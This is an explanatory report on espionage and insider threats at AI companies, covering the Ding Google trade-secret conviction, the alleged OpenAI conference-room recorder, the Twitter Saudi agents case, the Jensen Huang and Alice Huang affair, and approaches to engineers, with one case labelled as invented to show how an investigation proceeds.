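In early 2023 a hacker got into a forum where OpenAI employees talked to each other and took details of the company's AI designs. According to Huxiu, OpenAI told its staff at a meeting that April but didn't tell the public or the police, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and its executives didn't think he was connected to a foreign government. The FBI was better placed than the executives to judge whether he had such a connection.

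In the recorder case, the FBI arrested the engineer nine days after OpenAI staff found the device. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) cites both the FBI and the company. Much of the evidence came from ordinary security work. Prosecutors rely on camera footage and on a second device that OpenAI's security staff say they found in the engineer's bag. Forlini's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (2026) reproduces an image from the footage. The engineer is presumed innocent.

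A company that reports a case gives up control of the timing, its employees may have to testify, and a prosecution can draw public attention to the secret it wanted to protect. Courts can restrict access to trade secrets during a trial, but a company that only wants the person gone may prefer to dismiss him quietly. He can then apply for a job at another AI company, which may never learn why he left.

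### What the companies say about their security

OpenAI now describes its security as a matter of national importance, but in 2025 it more modestly called its security changes part of its investment in privacy and security. It said that no single incident had prompted them, Design & Reuse reports. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) cites unnamed people close to the company who said it had sped up the changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model, allegedly trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had already planned the changes and then sped them up.

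Anthropic told the Financial Times about its vetting, access controls and monitoring. It also warned in its stock-market filing that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure employees after they join. The warning carries more weight than a statement to a newspaper because investors can sue a company over a misleading filing. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced a stricter security standard for model weights, which the company adopted before it was sure its models required it.

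Nvidia has made no comparable statement about how it protects itself from spies. Ma reports that its board opened an investigation after Jensen Huang admitted to an affair, and that the board doesn't think the affair compromised company secrets or national security. The board has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The advertisements show that Nvidia monitors and investigates its staff, but not whether it divides up its offices, searches them for microphones, has anyone studying approaches to its engineers, or has ever sent a case to the FBI. Its recent counterintelligence hires may do some of these things.

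None of the three companies publishes how many investigations it opens, how many clear the employee, or how many it refers to the authorities.

### How the work fits together in an invented case

The following case is fictional. It combines duties from the advertisements with ordinary investigative practice.

Maya, a researcher at an AI company, tells the security team that her colleague Tom has twice asked her about the results of a project he doesn't work on. He has also mentioned a consultancy that pays well for advice. An investigator records what Maya heard separately from what she suspects, and asks her not to discuss it. Tom may simply want to change teams. The investigator agrees with the company's lawyers which of his records to examine and for which dates, so that the inquiry doesn't spread to unrelated parts of his life.

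The logs show that Tom opened 40 documents from the other project in three weeks and copied six of them to a private online storage account. The badge records show that he tried the door of that project's tented area one Sunday and couldn't get in. The investigator also learns that Tom's manager had asked him to review three of the 40 documents, which explains why he opened those. Meanwhile, a threat intelligence engineer looks up the consultancy and finds that its website was registered two months ago and shares a server with a fake recruitment site that another AI company had reported.

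The investigator now knows that six files left the company, but not whether anyone else has received them or who is behind the consultancy. She also has to decide whether the company should cut off Tom's access. If it does, he will realise that he is being investigated and may delete messages, but if it doesn't, he may copy more files. She asks the engineers to block further copying under cover of a general software update, and to save the existing logs in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

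Two investigators then interview Tom. They start with open questions about his work and show him the records only after he has given his own account. He says he copied the files to read them at home, and that the consultancy paid him $3,000 for two phone calls about published research. The investigators ask to see his messages with the consultancy, but he refuses. The company can't make him unlock his personal phone, though it can dismiss him for copying the files.

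The company's lawyers decide to call the FBI. They hand over a timeline, the preserved logs, the notes of both interviews and the information about the website, and they mark which points are established and which are guesses. From then on, the company has to be careful about searching anything at the agents' request, because a court may treat that as a government search, which normally requires a warrant.

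The FBI may recognise the consultancy from another case. Or it may find that the consultancy is an ordinary firm that bought cheap space on a badly run server, in which case Tom has broken a company rule and Maya has reported a colleague who was not a spy. Either way, their company may hear very little, because the FBI doesn't have to tell it how the inquiry ended.

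## What have employees been accused or convicted of taking?

The best-documented public case of an employee stealing from an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, a Google software engineer who copied the company's plans for AI supercomputers while starting a business in China. On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, leaving only the theft convictions. The other major case, against former OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan, has not reached trial.

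### What Ding copied from Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps graphics chips do AI work efficiently in its data centres. The job gave him authorized access to confidential documents about the hardware, the software that manages it and the AI models it supports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets Ding took into seven categories. Several concern the tensor processing unit, or TPU, a chip Google designs for its own AI work. He took the chip's instruction set and internal specifications, the designs of the machines that hold the chips, and design documents for the software that runs them. Other files described the systems Google builds around graphics chips bought from another company, and a network card it designed to move data quickly between machines. Some of the chip designs were meant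 to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

The indictment's general description of the secrets covers the hardware and software used to train AI models and does not mention model weights. A start-up could do little with the TPU designs unless it found a factory to make the chips. The management software was probably more useful to Ding, because its methods also apply to chips a company can buy and his start-up proposed to develop similar software.

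Published totals for the former Google engineer's theft differ because they count different things. The government said he transferred 1,255 documents, totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said 105 of the documents were trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's verdict announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages, which probably refers to those 105 documents.

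Ding made his first upload on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He copied material from Google's internal documents into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account on Google's cloud service. Google's software monitored certain transfers out of its network, but prosecutors said his method helped him evade immediate detection. A new PDF made from notes lacks the original document's file name and history, which monitoring software often checks. An upload from a Google laptop to a Google service may also have looked routine.

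### His companies in China

About three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Beijing company developing software to speed up AI training. The emails showed that the executive had offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. He did not tell Google about either company, although his employment agreement barred outside work directly related to Google's business.

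Zhisuan joined MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups, and gave an affiliate of the programme a seven per cent stake in return for investment. On 24 November 2023 Ding presented the company to investors in Beijing. Bloomberg Government reports that he told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputing technology. Five days after the presentation he circulated a document that referred to his experience with Google's platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

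Most of the evidence about the Chinese government also dates from that autumn. In November Ding sent colleagues slides that quoted national policies on AI. In December he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme, a state scheme that rewards people for bringing research from abroad, and wrote that his product would help China reach an international level of computing power. A Zhisuan memo from the same month described plans to sell services to government agencies and universities. Prosecutors read these documents as proof that he meant to help the Chinese state. The documents also resemble an ordinary start-up pitch in a country where the government is a large customer and investors like companies to fit official policy.

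### How Google found out

Google's monitoring missed all of Ding's uploads except the last, on 2 December 2023, when he sent more files to a second personal account while in China. A Google investigator questioned him by 8 December. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave Google. He then signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any confidential material. He did not mention the more than 1,000 files in his first account.

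The company logged file transfers, so it could have used its own records to contradict him, but apparently nobody searched far enough back. On 14 December he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned by email. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he did this after signing the statement.

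On 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared at the Beijing event as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his activity history, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Investigators also watched footage from the entrance to his building, which showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, when Ding was in China. Bloomberg Government identifies this employee as one of Ding's former interns. Google had an automatic alert for employees who badged in at one place while logging in from another, so the scans could have triggered it if Ding used the network on those days.

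Google's staff collected the laptop from his home on 4 January 2024. The FBI searched the home two days later, the day before his flight.

More than 19 months had passed since the first upload, and almost eight since the end of the main series. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft. That is true of the December files, but Google learned of the others only because it heard about a talk Ding gave in public. If he had been more discreet in Beijing, he might have boarded his flight without anyone at Google knowing about those files.

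The extent of the harm is less clear. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". The prosecution argued that Ding could later use the files to skip much of the work of designing a supercomputer.

### Why the espionage counts failed

Ding's lawyers spent much of their defence arguing that Google had protected the documents too poorly for them to count as trade secrets. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google labelled confidential material incoherently. Prosecutors pointed to badge readers, guards, confidentiality agreements, training and transfer logs, and said that Google restricted the trade secrets to staff who worked on the subject. After an 11-day trial, the jury took three hours to convict Ding on every count.

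Before the trial, Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage charges because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused, Courthouse News reported, because the statute contains no such requirement. Prosecutors had to prove only that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled.

Prosecutors failed to prove even that, largely because of the dates. At trial they said Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their best evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September 2023 and later. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer the earlier intention from the later conduct. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have had the plan from the start. They also argued that he was continuing the same crime when he downloaded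 the files in December 2023, and that by then the evidence of his intentions was stronger. Chhabria answered that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. Fondo said a few sentences at trial could have fixed the problem.

On 29 June Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, finding enough evidence that Ding had meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of economic espionage. He wrote that the trial had revealed no link between the Chinese state and the people Ding worked with in China, in a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He also saw no sign that Ding intended to hand the secrets to an official. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes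 the ruling's phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which does not suggest a trained agent.

Chhabria found that prosecutors had not proved the link to China that the statute requires. The Next Web overstated that requirement when it summarised the ruling as a failure to prove that Ding was working for China; a weaker link would have been enough.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller puts the fine at $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. By October Ding was appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

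### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that his LinkedIn profile lists an earlier job at Meta. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the allegations in the FBI complaint against him.

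On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper. The company worked out that it had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. Camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorized to enter it or attend meetings there. Executives often used the room to discuss unreleased research, product plans, business deals and dealings with government.

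The evidence about a second recorder dates from 5 October. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* includes a Justice Department image from that day, captioned as showing Alfozan planting a hidden device. OpenAI's security staff say they found another recorder in his bag. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and he first appeared in court four days later.

If the complaint is right, OpenAI found the first recorder about two days after it was installed, much faster than Google found Ding's files. The comparison is slightly unfair to Google, because a recorder is a physical object in a room that people use every day, while Google's investigators had to notice a few documents among the huge number that its engineers open. The discovery is good evidence of OpenAI's defences only if staff found the recorder in a planned search rather than by luck.

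Once staff found the recorder on 30 September, its owner could no longer retrieve any sound stored on it. Whether any recordings had left the building before then depends partly on what Alfozan was doing near the room on the earlier dates. A search team would find no trace of a recorder that someone had hidden behind the television for an afternoon and then taken away. Unless investigators can decrypt the device that staff found, they cannot tell the company which conversations it captured.

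### The charge and the dispute over Saudi Arabia

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the conversations contained trade secrets, that he passed anything on, or that any government was involved.

The officials who announced the arrest nonetheless called it a matter of national security. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, talked about protecting American technology from "foreign threats", and the FBI's director, Kash Patel, called such work one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities". Neither statement is evidence that Alfozan worked for anyone else.

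Prosecutors have described Alfozan's Saudi connections mainly to argue that he might flee. They allege that he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and was preparing to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. His wife and infant son flew business class to Saudi Arabia in October, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought. Prosecutors also describe extensive communications between Alfozan and Saudi officials. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that a judge ordered him in October to stay in custody after prosecutors cited his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia".

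These allegations are more relevant to whether he might flee than to whether he spied. Powerful friends abroad would make it easier for him to leave, whether or not he ever recorded anything for them. The tickets are the most suggestive detail, since military officials don't usually pay for an engineer's family to travel, but the official could be a relative or a friend. The case for espionage would be much stronger if investigators found that someone in Saudi Arabia had asked for, paid for or received the recordings.

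Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, used that gap to seek his release. In a November motion, he wrote that prosecutors had admitted they had "found no new evidence to support the theory" that his client was stealing trade secrets, or the "speculation" that he was an unregistered Saudi agent. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) includes this wording, relaying a CNBC report. This is the defence's account of what prosecutors conceded, and "no new evidence" does not rule out earlier evidence. Prosecutors replied that the motion "appears to presume, without support, that the government's investigation is complete."

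The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, granted Alfozan bail on 24 November. He cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The decision did not determine Alfozan's guilt, because bail depends on whether a defendant will return to court or endanger anyone. But six weeks after the arrest, a judge who had heard both sides was not persuaded by the espionage theory.

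Alfozan's bond is $1 million. He is to pay $500,000, and three long-standing friends guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He also has to wear an ankle monitor. KQED reports that the Saudi government had offered to pay an indeterminate and "possibly limitless" amount. A bond works by giving the defendant something to lose, so it does little to keep him in the country if a government covers the loss. Most people would hesitate, however, to leave three friends with the bill.

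Prosecutors asked the court on 25 November to revoke Alfozan's release, arguing that he had as much reason to leave as when the court first detained him. His lawyer, Rizk, answered that Alfozan was fully complying with the conditions of his release, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The hearing was set for 3 December. Alfozan is contesting the criminal charge.

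### The Twitter precedent

In November 2019, federal prosecutors in San Francisco charged two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, with acting as unregistered agents of Saudi Arabia. They brought the same charge against a Saudi marketing executive who they said served as a go-between. The two employees allegedly looked up private information about Twitter users, including critics of the Saudi government. Alzabarah, an engineer, allegedly viewed data from more than 6,000 accounts in 2015.

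Prosecutors used section 951, the foreign-agent law. The espionage statute used against Ding would have fit the case poorly, because a phone number that helps a government find a dissident is not a trade secret in any ordinary sense.

Prosecutors had evidence that Abouammo was paid. A Saudi official gave him a luxury watch, and he received about $300,000, part of it through a relative's bank account in Lebanon. In 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as a foreign agent and of several related crimes, including money laundering and falsifying a record, but acquitted him on five other counts. A judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. He later appealed to the Supreme Court over where prosecutors could try him for falsifying the record, but that appeal did not dispute that he had acted as an agent.

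Alzabarah has not stood trial. Twitter confronted him in December 2015, took his laptop and put him on leave, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. By then he had been looking at users' data for about six months. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Twitter had learned of the danger from Western intelligence officials, so the company seems to have needed outside help to detect him. His departure probably helps explain why prosecutors in the OpenAI case have fought so hard over bail.

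Alfozan's alleged contacts with Saudi officials resemble those in the Twitter case. Prosecutors could charge him under the same law if they found comparable evidence, but so far they have not.

### Why a state's role is hard to prove

| Case | Charge | What prosecutors must prove about a foreign state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Economic espionage | He intended or knew that the theft would benefit it | Jury convicted, judge acquitted |
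| Ding, Google | Theft of trade secrets | Nothing | Convicted, under appeal |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Intercepting oral communications | Nothing | Awaiting trial |
| Abouammo, Twitter | Acting as an unregistered foreign agent | He agreed to act under its direction or control | Convicted |

A jury convicted Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric's power business, of conspiring to commit economic espionage on facts fairly close to Ding's, although prosecutors failed to win convictions on several other counts. Zheng took turbine secrets while starting companies in China. He hid some files inside others before emailing them out, and he sought money and partnerships from Chinese government bodies and universities, according to Midpage's *United States v. Zheng* (2024). A conspiracy charge suits this kind of evidence better than one tied to particular downloads, because the crime is an agreement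 that can last for years. Zheng also dealt with state bodies while he was building his businesses, whereas Ding mostly approached them after he had finished copying the files.

Prosecutors can also fail to convict a state-owned company. The United States charged Fujian Jinhua, a chipmaker owned by the Chinese state, with economic espionage in 2018. The Daily Journal reported that a judge acquitted the company after a trial without a jury, in a one-page order that did not discuss the reasons. A theft for the company's benefit would almost by definition benefit a body that the state controls, so the prosecution may have failed to prove that the company took part in a theft.

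It is hard to prove that an employee stole for a foreign government, partly because the officials who could testify about what they asked for live abroad and won't answer an American subpoena. Their bank records and messages are usually out of reach too. American intelligence agencies may have intercepted something useful, but using it in court can reveal how they obtained it, and they sometimes prefer to lose the case. If a foreign intelligence service recruits through a consultancy or an investor, the employee can also say, perhaps truthfully, that he never knew a government was involved.

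It is also hard to prove that a theft was meant to help a foreign government because the remaining evidence often looks ordinary. Founders in China apply for state money, and Saudi professionals abroad may know people close to the royal family, which holds many of the country's senior posts. A prosecutor who treats such ties as proof of espionage will accuse many innocent people, so judges are right to ask for a message, a payment or an instruction that connects the tie to the theft. Companies seldom have access to such evidence. Google's logs could show what Ding copied and when, but not whom he hoped to please.

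The government can act against a company without meeting the standard of a criminal trial. In October 2026, two months after Chhabria's acquittal, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

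## How do foreign services approach engineers and executives?

Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang is the most senior figure in the AI industry whom foreign intelligence has allegedly approached. American officials reportedly believe that China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service, recruited a businesswoman named Alice Huang to get close to him. Nobody has publicly proven this. China's foreign ministry calls the allegation "purely unsubstantiated", IANS reports, and Jensen Huang says he did not think Alice Huang was a spy while he was dealing with her.

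### The affair and Huang's resignation

Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, was an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. *Beyond Nvidia* (2026), an article based on a New York Times investigation, reports that she worked directly for the ministry. Her tasks, it says, were to learn about Nvidia's most advanced hardware and to develop a relationship with Jensen Huang that could eventually help Beijing obtain restricted chips. Ma adds that, according to press reports, surveillance revealed her passing information to Beijing. If that is right, it is much stronger evidence that she worked for the ministry than her closeness to Jensen Huang is. But Ma doesn't describe the information, and a businesswoman with interests in China may have other reasons to talk to officials there.

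On 5 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of three House committees described a Chinese businesswoman reportedly close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang as a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset, relying on press reports rather than any finding of their own. They also asked Huang to explain his dealings with her, according to TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang*.

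In an email to staff on 8 November, which the company published as Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*, Huang admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife but did not name Alice Huang. In his later statement to the Senate, he mentions "my affairs" and, separately, his "interactions with Alice Huang". News organisations report that he has acknowledged an affair with her, and lawmakers who have questioned him treat it as a fact, but whom she was working for is disputed.

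Nvidia announced the same day that a committee of independent directors would investigate, with help from outside lawyers. The board said it had "no reason to believe" that the affair had compromised national security or company secrets. It said this when the investigation began and has not yet published any findings, though the press has often repeated the statement as if it were the investigation's result.

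Huang resigned three days later. Nvidia's stock-market filing gives the date as 11 November, according to *Jensen Huang resigns as NVIDIA CEO; CFO Colette Kress named interim CEO* (secwatch.observer, 2026), and Nvidia announced the resignation on the 12th. Chief financial officer Colette Kress took over temporarily, and Harvey Jones became the board's first chair. Jones then said the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026).

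The board changed its mind within days, voting unanimously on 23 November to reinstate Huang, a day after President Trump publicly urged Nvidia to take him back. Nvidia said the directors were satisfied with Huang's candour and, after hearing from senior levels of the US government, confident that his return posed no national security risk. Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, according to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. One governance expert saw a "lack of courage" in the directors' decision, according to CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said*.

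The government's assurance has some value because the government should know more than the board about what any surveillance picked up. But it is less reliable coming from a president who is a close ally of Huang and wanted him back. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Huang told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board. The assurance also covers Huang's loyalty and the risk of his return, but a loyal executive can still have told a friend too much.

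### What Megaspeed does with Nvidia's chips

Megaspeed rents out access to Nvidia chips, according to *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026). Its customers pay to train or run AI models remotely on machines in South-East Asian data centres.

This business matters to Washington because a Chinese company could use a foreign cloud company to get around American restrictions on chip sales. The cloud company could buy the chips and secretly send them on to China, which officials call diversion, or it could keep them in Malaysia, for example, and let the Chinese company use them over the internet. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, raised both possibilities in his opening statement on 3 December (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

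Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, acquired $4.8 billion of Nvidia equipment between June 2024 and February 2026, according to *Nvidia Probes Jensen Huang Over China Espionage Claims* (Mills, 2026). Mills, who writes for a small news site, also reports that inspectors found Nvidia equipment still sealed at Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre, and that the Commerce Department opened an investigation. The sealed equipment may have been waiting for shipment elsewhere, since a rental company earns nothing from machines it isn't using, but new data centres also often wait for power or cooling. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* reports that the offices have added to suspicions that the company is a front for the Chinese government.

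Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 and that outside lawyers are conducting an internal investigation, according to PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026). The United States has blacklisted the company and its affiliates, which now need a special licence to do business there, according to *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026).

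If the New York Times is right about the ministry's aims, Beijing wanted Jensen Huang's help to get finished chips at least as much as it wanted his secrets. A finished chip, unlike a stolen design, works as soon as someone installs it. A chief executive is a better contact than an engineer for getting chips, because he can vouch for a customer or ask his staff to look into its problems. But smugglers can make a great deal of money without help from an intelligence service, so proof that Megaspeed diverted chips would not show that Alice Huang was a spy.

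### What Huang and Teter told Congress

House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, for nine hours the next day. Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. So far, most of what the public knows about the House interviews comes from lawmakers who are very critical of Nvidia, some of whom want a new export-control law by the end of the year. The transcripts may support a less critical account.

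Huang stated his position most clearly in his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026). He wrote that he never gave Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information, and that during their interactions he "did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset or a spy". That wording leaves open what he thinks now. He also wrote that the US government never gave him a defensive briefing about her, which is a warning to someone officials think a foreign service is targeting.

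Huang wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. At the hearing, he accepted that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into the country but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Some lawmakers accused him of lying about the company's chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

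Teter's interview gave more detail about how Alice Huang's connections worked in practice. *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republicans, reports that Teter learned in 2025 that Jensen Huang and two other senior Nvidia executives had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer and discussed a Singapore government investigation of her. Teter understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on" with Megaspeed. He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, and then to Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office. Kessler referred him to the enforcement staff, who replied that it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation.

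Lawmakers asked Teter whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to her. He said one "must consider the possibility". The episode shows how an executive's friend could get a company's top lawyer to ask questions for her, though the enquiries apparently produced nothing. It doesn't show that she was a spy, since anyone under investigation would want to know how it was going. Nvidia also had its own reasons to ask about a customer that was buying so many of its chips.

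Teter said he ordered a halt to sales to Megaspeed in October 2025. According to the Republican summary, Alice Huang asked a group of Nvidia employees for a job in government affairs in China in May 2026, while Jensen Huang was in Beijing. *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026) reports a different account from Representative Gregory Meeks, who said Teter had testified that she asked Jensen Huang himself. Either way, she did not get the job. It would have given her regular access to Nvidia's staff and plans, which a foreign service would value. She had also recently left her previous employer, so she may have wanted the job for ordinary reasons.

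The devices Huang took to China are a separate concern. Huang said he had taken his own laptop and phone there, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), a statement by John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China. Teter said he normally took loaner devices. If Huang's devices held confidential material, Chinese intelligence might have been able to copy it without Alice Huang's help, though nobody has reported that this happened. Moolenaar was also shocked when Teter said he had never heard of the Ministry of State Security.

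Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told reporters that Teter's testimony "absolutely" contradicted Huang's, but said he believed Teter had not known about the affair. Nvidia said Teter's testimony built on Huang's. Huang had told the House that Teter was responsible for export compliance, according to ABC News' *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (2026), so each man stood to gain from an account in which the other knew more. Teter told the committee that he had "personal feelings" about Huang's reinstatement, partly because he believes Huang withheld information from him.

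The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026). A witness has to hand over evidence but is not necessarily under suspicion.

Some of the contacts Teter described were ordinary business dealings with no alleged spy. According to the Republican summary, in early 2026 he showed Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies the draft national security conditions for selling them an advanced chip, the H200, then passed their proposed changes to the US government. The summary says he did this to assist Kessler, who had sent him the draft.

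### What Nvidia changed

On 17 November Nvidia created a board committee to oversee national security, export controls and trade risk. The committee has three members, meets at least four times a year and hires its own outside experts. Nvidia's existing national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to the committee, and to the chief executive on daily business.

In his Senate statement, Huang listed two new posts, a chief compliance officer and a vice-president of global intelligence. Nvidia had only begun looking for the compliance officer on 23 November. He also mentioned Fleet Intelligence, technology meant to help detect chip smuggling, and promised better security training. The chief security officer will report directly to Huang.

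Most of these changes are aimed at smuggling, but the new reporting lines could also help if a foreign service targeted the chief executive. A chief security officer who reports to Huang can reach him quickly, but may hesitate to question his private life because Huang can fire him. The board committee gives security staff someone else to tell. It is uncertain whether they would use it, since Nvidia already had a national security team, and had made most of its 16 counterintelligence hires of the year, before the affair became public. Huang's list doesn't require executives to disclose a close relationship with a customer, a rule that would have covered this case whether or not Alice Huang was a spy.

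### Approaches to engineers

Earlier in 2026 a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division at an Equinox gym in New York. She claimed to come from a small Californian town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. The engineer told the New York Times that something "felt off". He reported her to Google's security team, who told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the newspaper, IANS reports.

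If the woman was a spy, she had probably researched him. A shared home region gives two strangers something to talk about and a reason to trust each other, and a patient researcher could find out where an engineer grew up from an old school page or a relative's social media. The gym would also have been a useful place to approach him, because people go there alone and at regular times, and they don't need a conference badge to get in.

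But someone from a small Californian town could move to New York and talk to a stranger at the gym without being a spy. The second source makes it more likely that the engineer described the events correctly, but doesn't show that Google's security team was right about the woman. The team may have had better evidence, such as a false name or a similar report from another employee, but Google has not made any such evidence public.

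A member of that team estimated that suspected honey traps, meaning romantic or sexual approaches made to obtain secrets or influence, had nearly doubled over the last year. This is one person's estimate, and it could mean a rise from six cases to eleven or from 60 to 110. Suspected cases can also rise because staff start reporting approaches they used to ignore, and the companies have been telling them to be more careful.

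The number of reports can be misleading, as figures from the defence industry show. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees companies that handle classified work, received more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts in the 2025 fiscal year, down from about 32,000. But incidents in which it concluded that foreigners had sought sensitive information or technology rose from more than 2,700 to about 2,900. Even contractors with years of security training filed about eight reports for every incident the agency identified. Few of these incidents are likely to have been honey traps, because foreign buyers and researchers also seek technology by email or through business proposals.

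Someone interested in a company's staff may also follow them. Constantin lists a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, the data-analysis company, among the cases that have drawn Silicon Valley's attention to state espionage. The charge doesn't by itself show that he worked for the Russian state. An intelligence officer who follows an employee can learn about their habits, their friends and perhaps an affair. Being followed can also frighten the employee, which helps a service that wants to intimidate the company but hinders one that wants to befriend its staff. In either case the employee needs protection, which a company may overlook if it treats the matter only as a possible leak.

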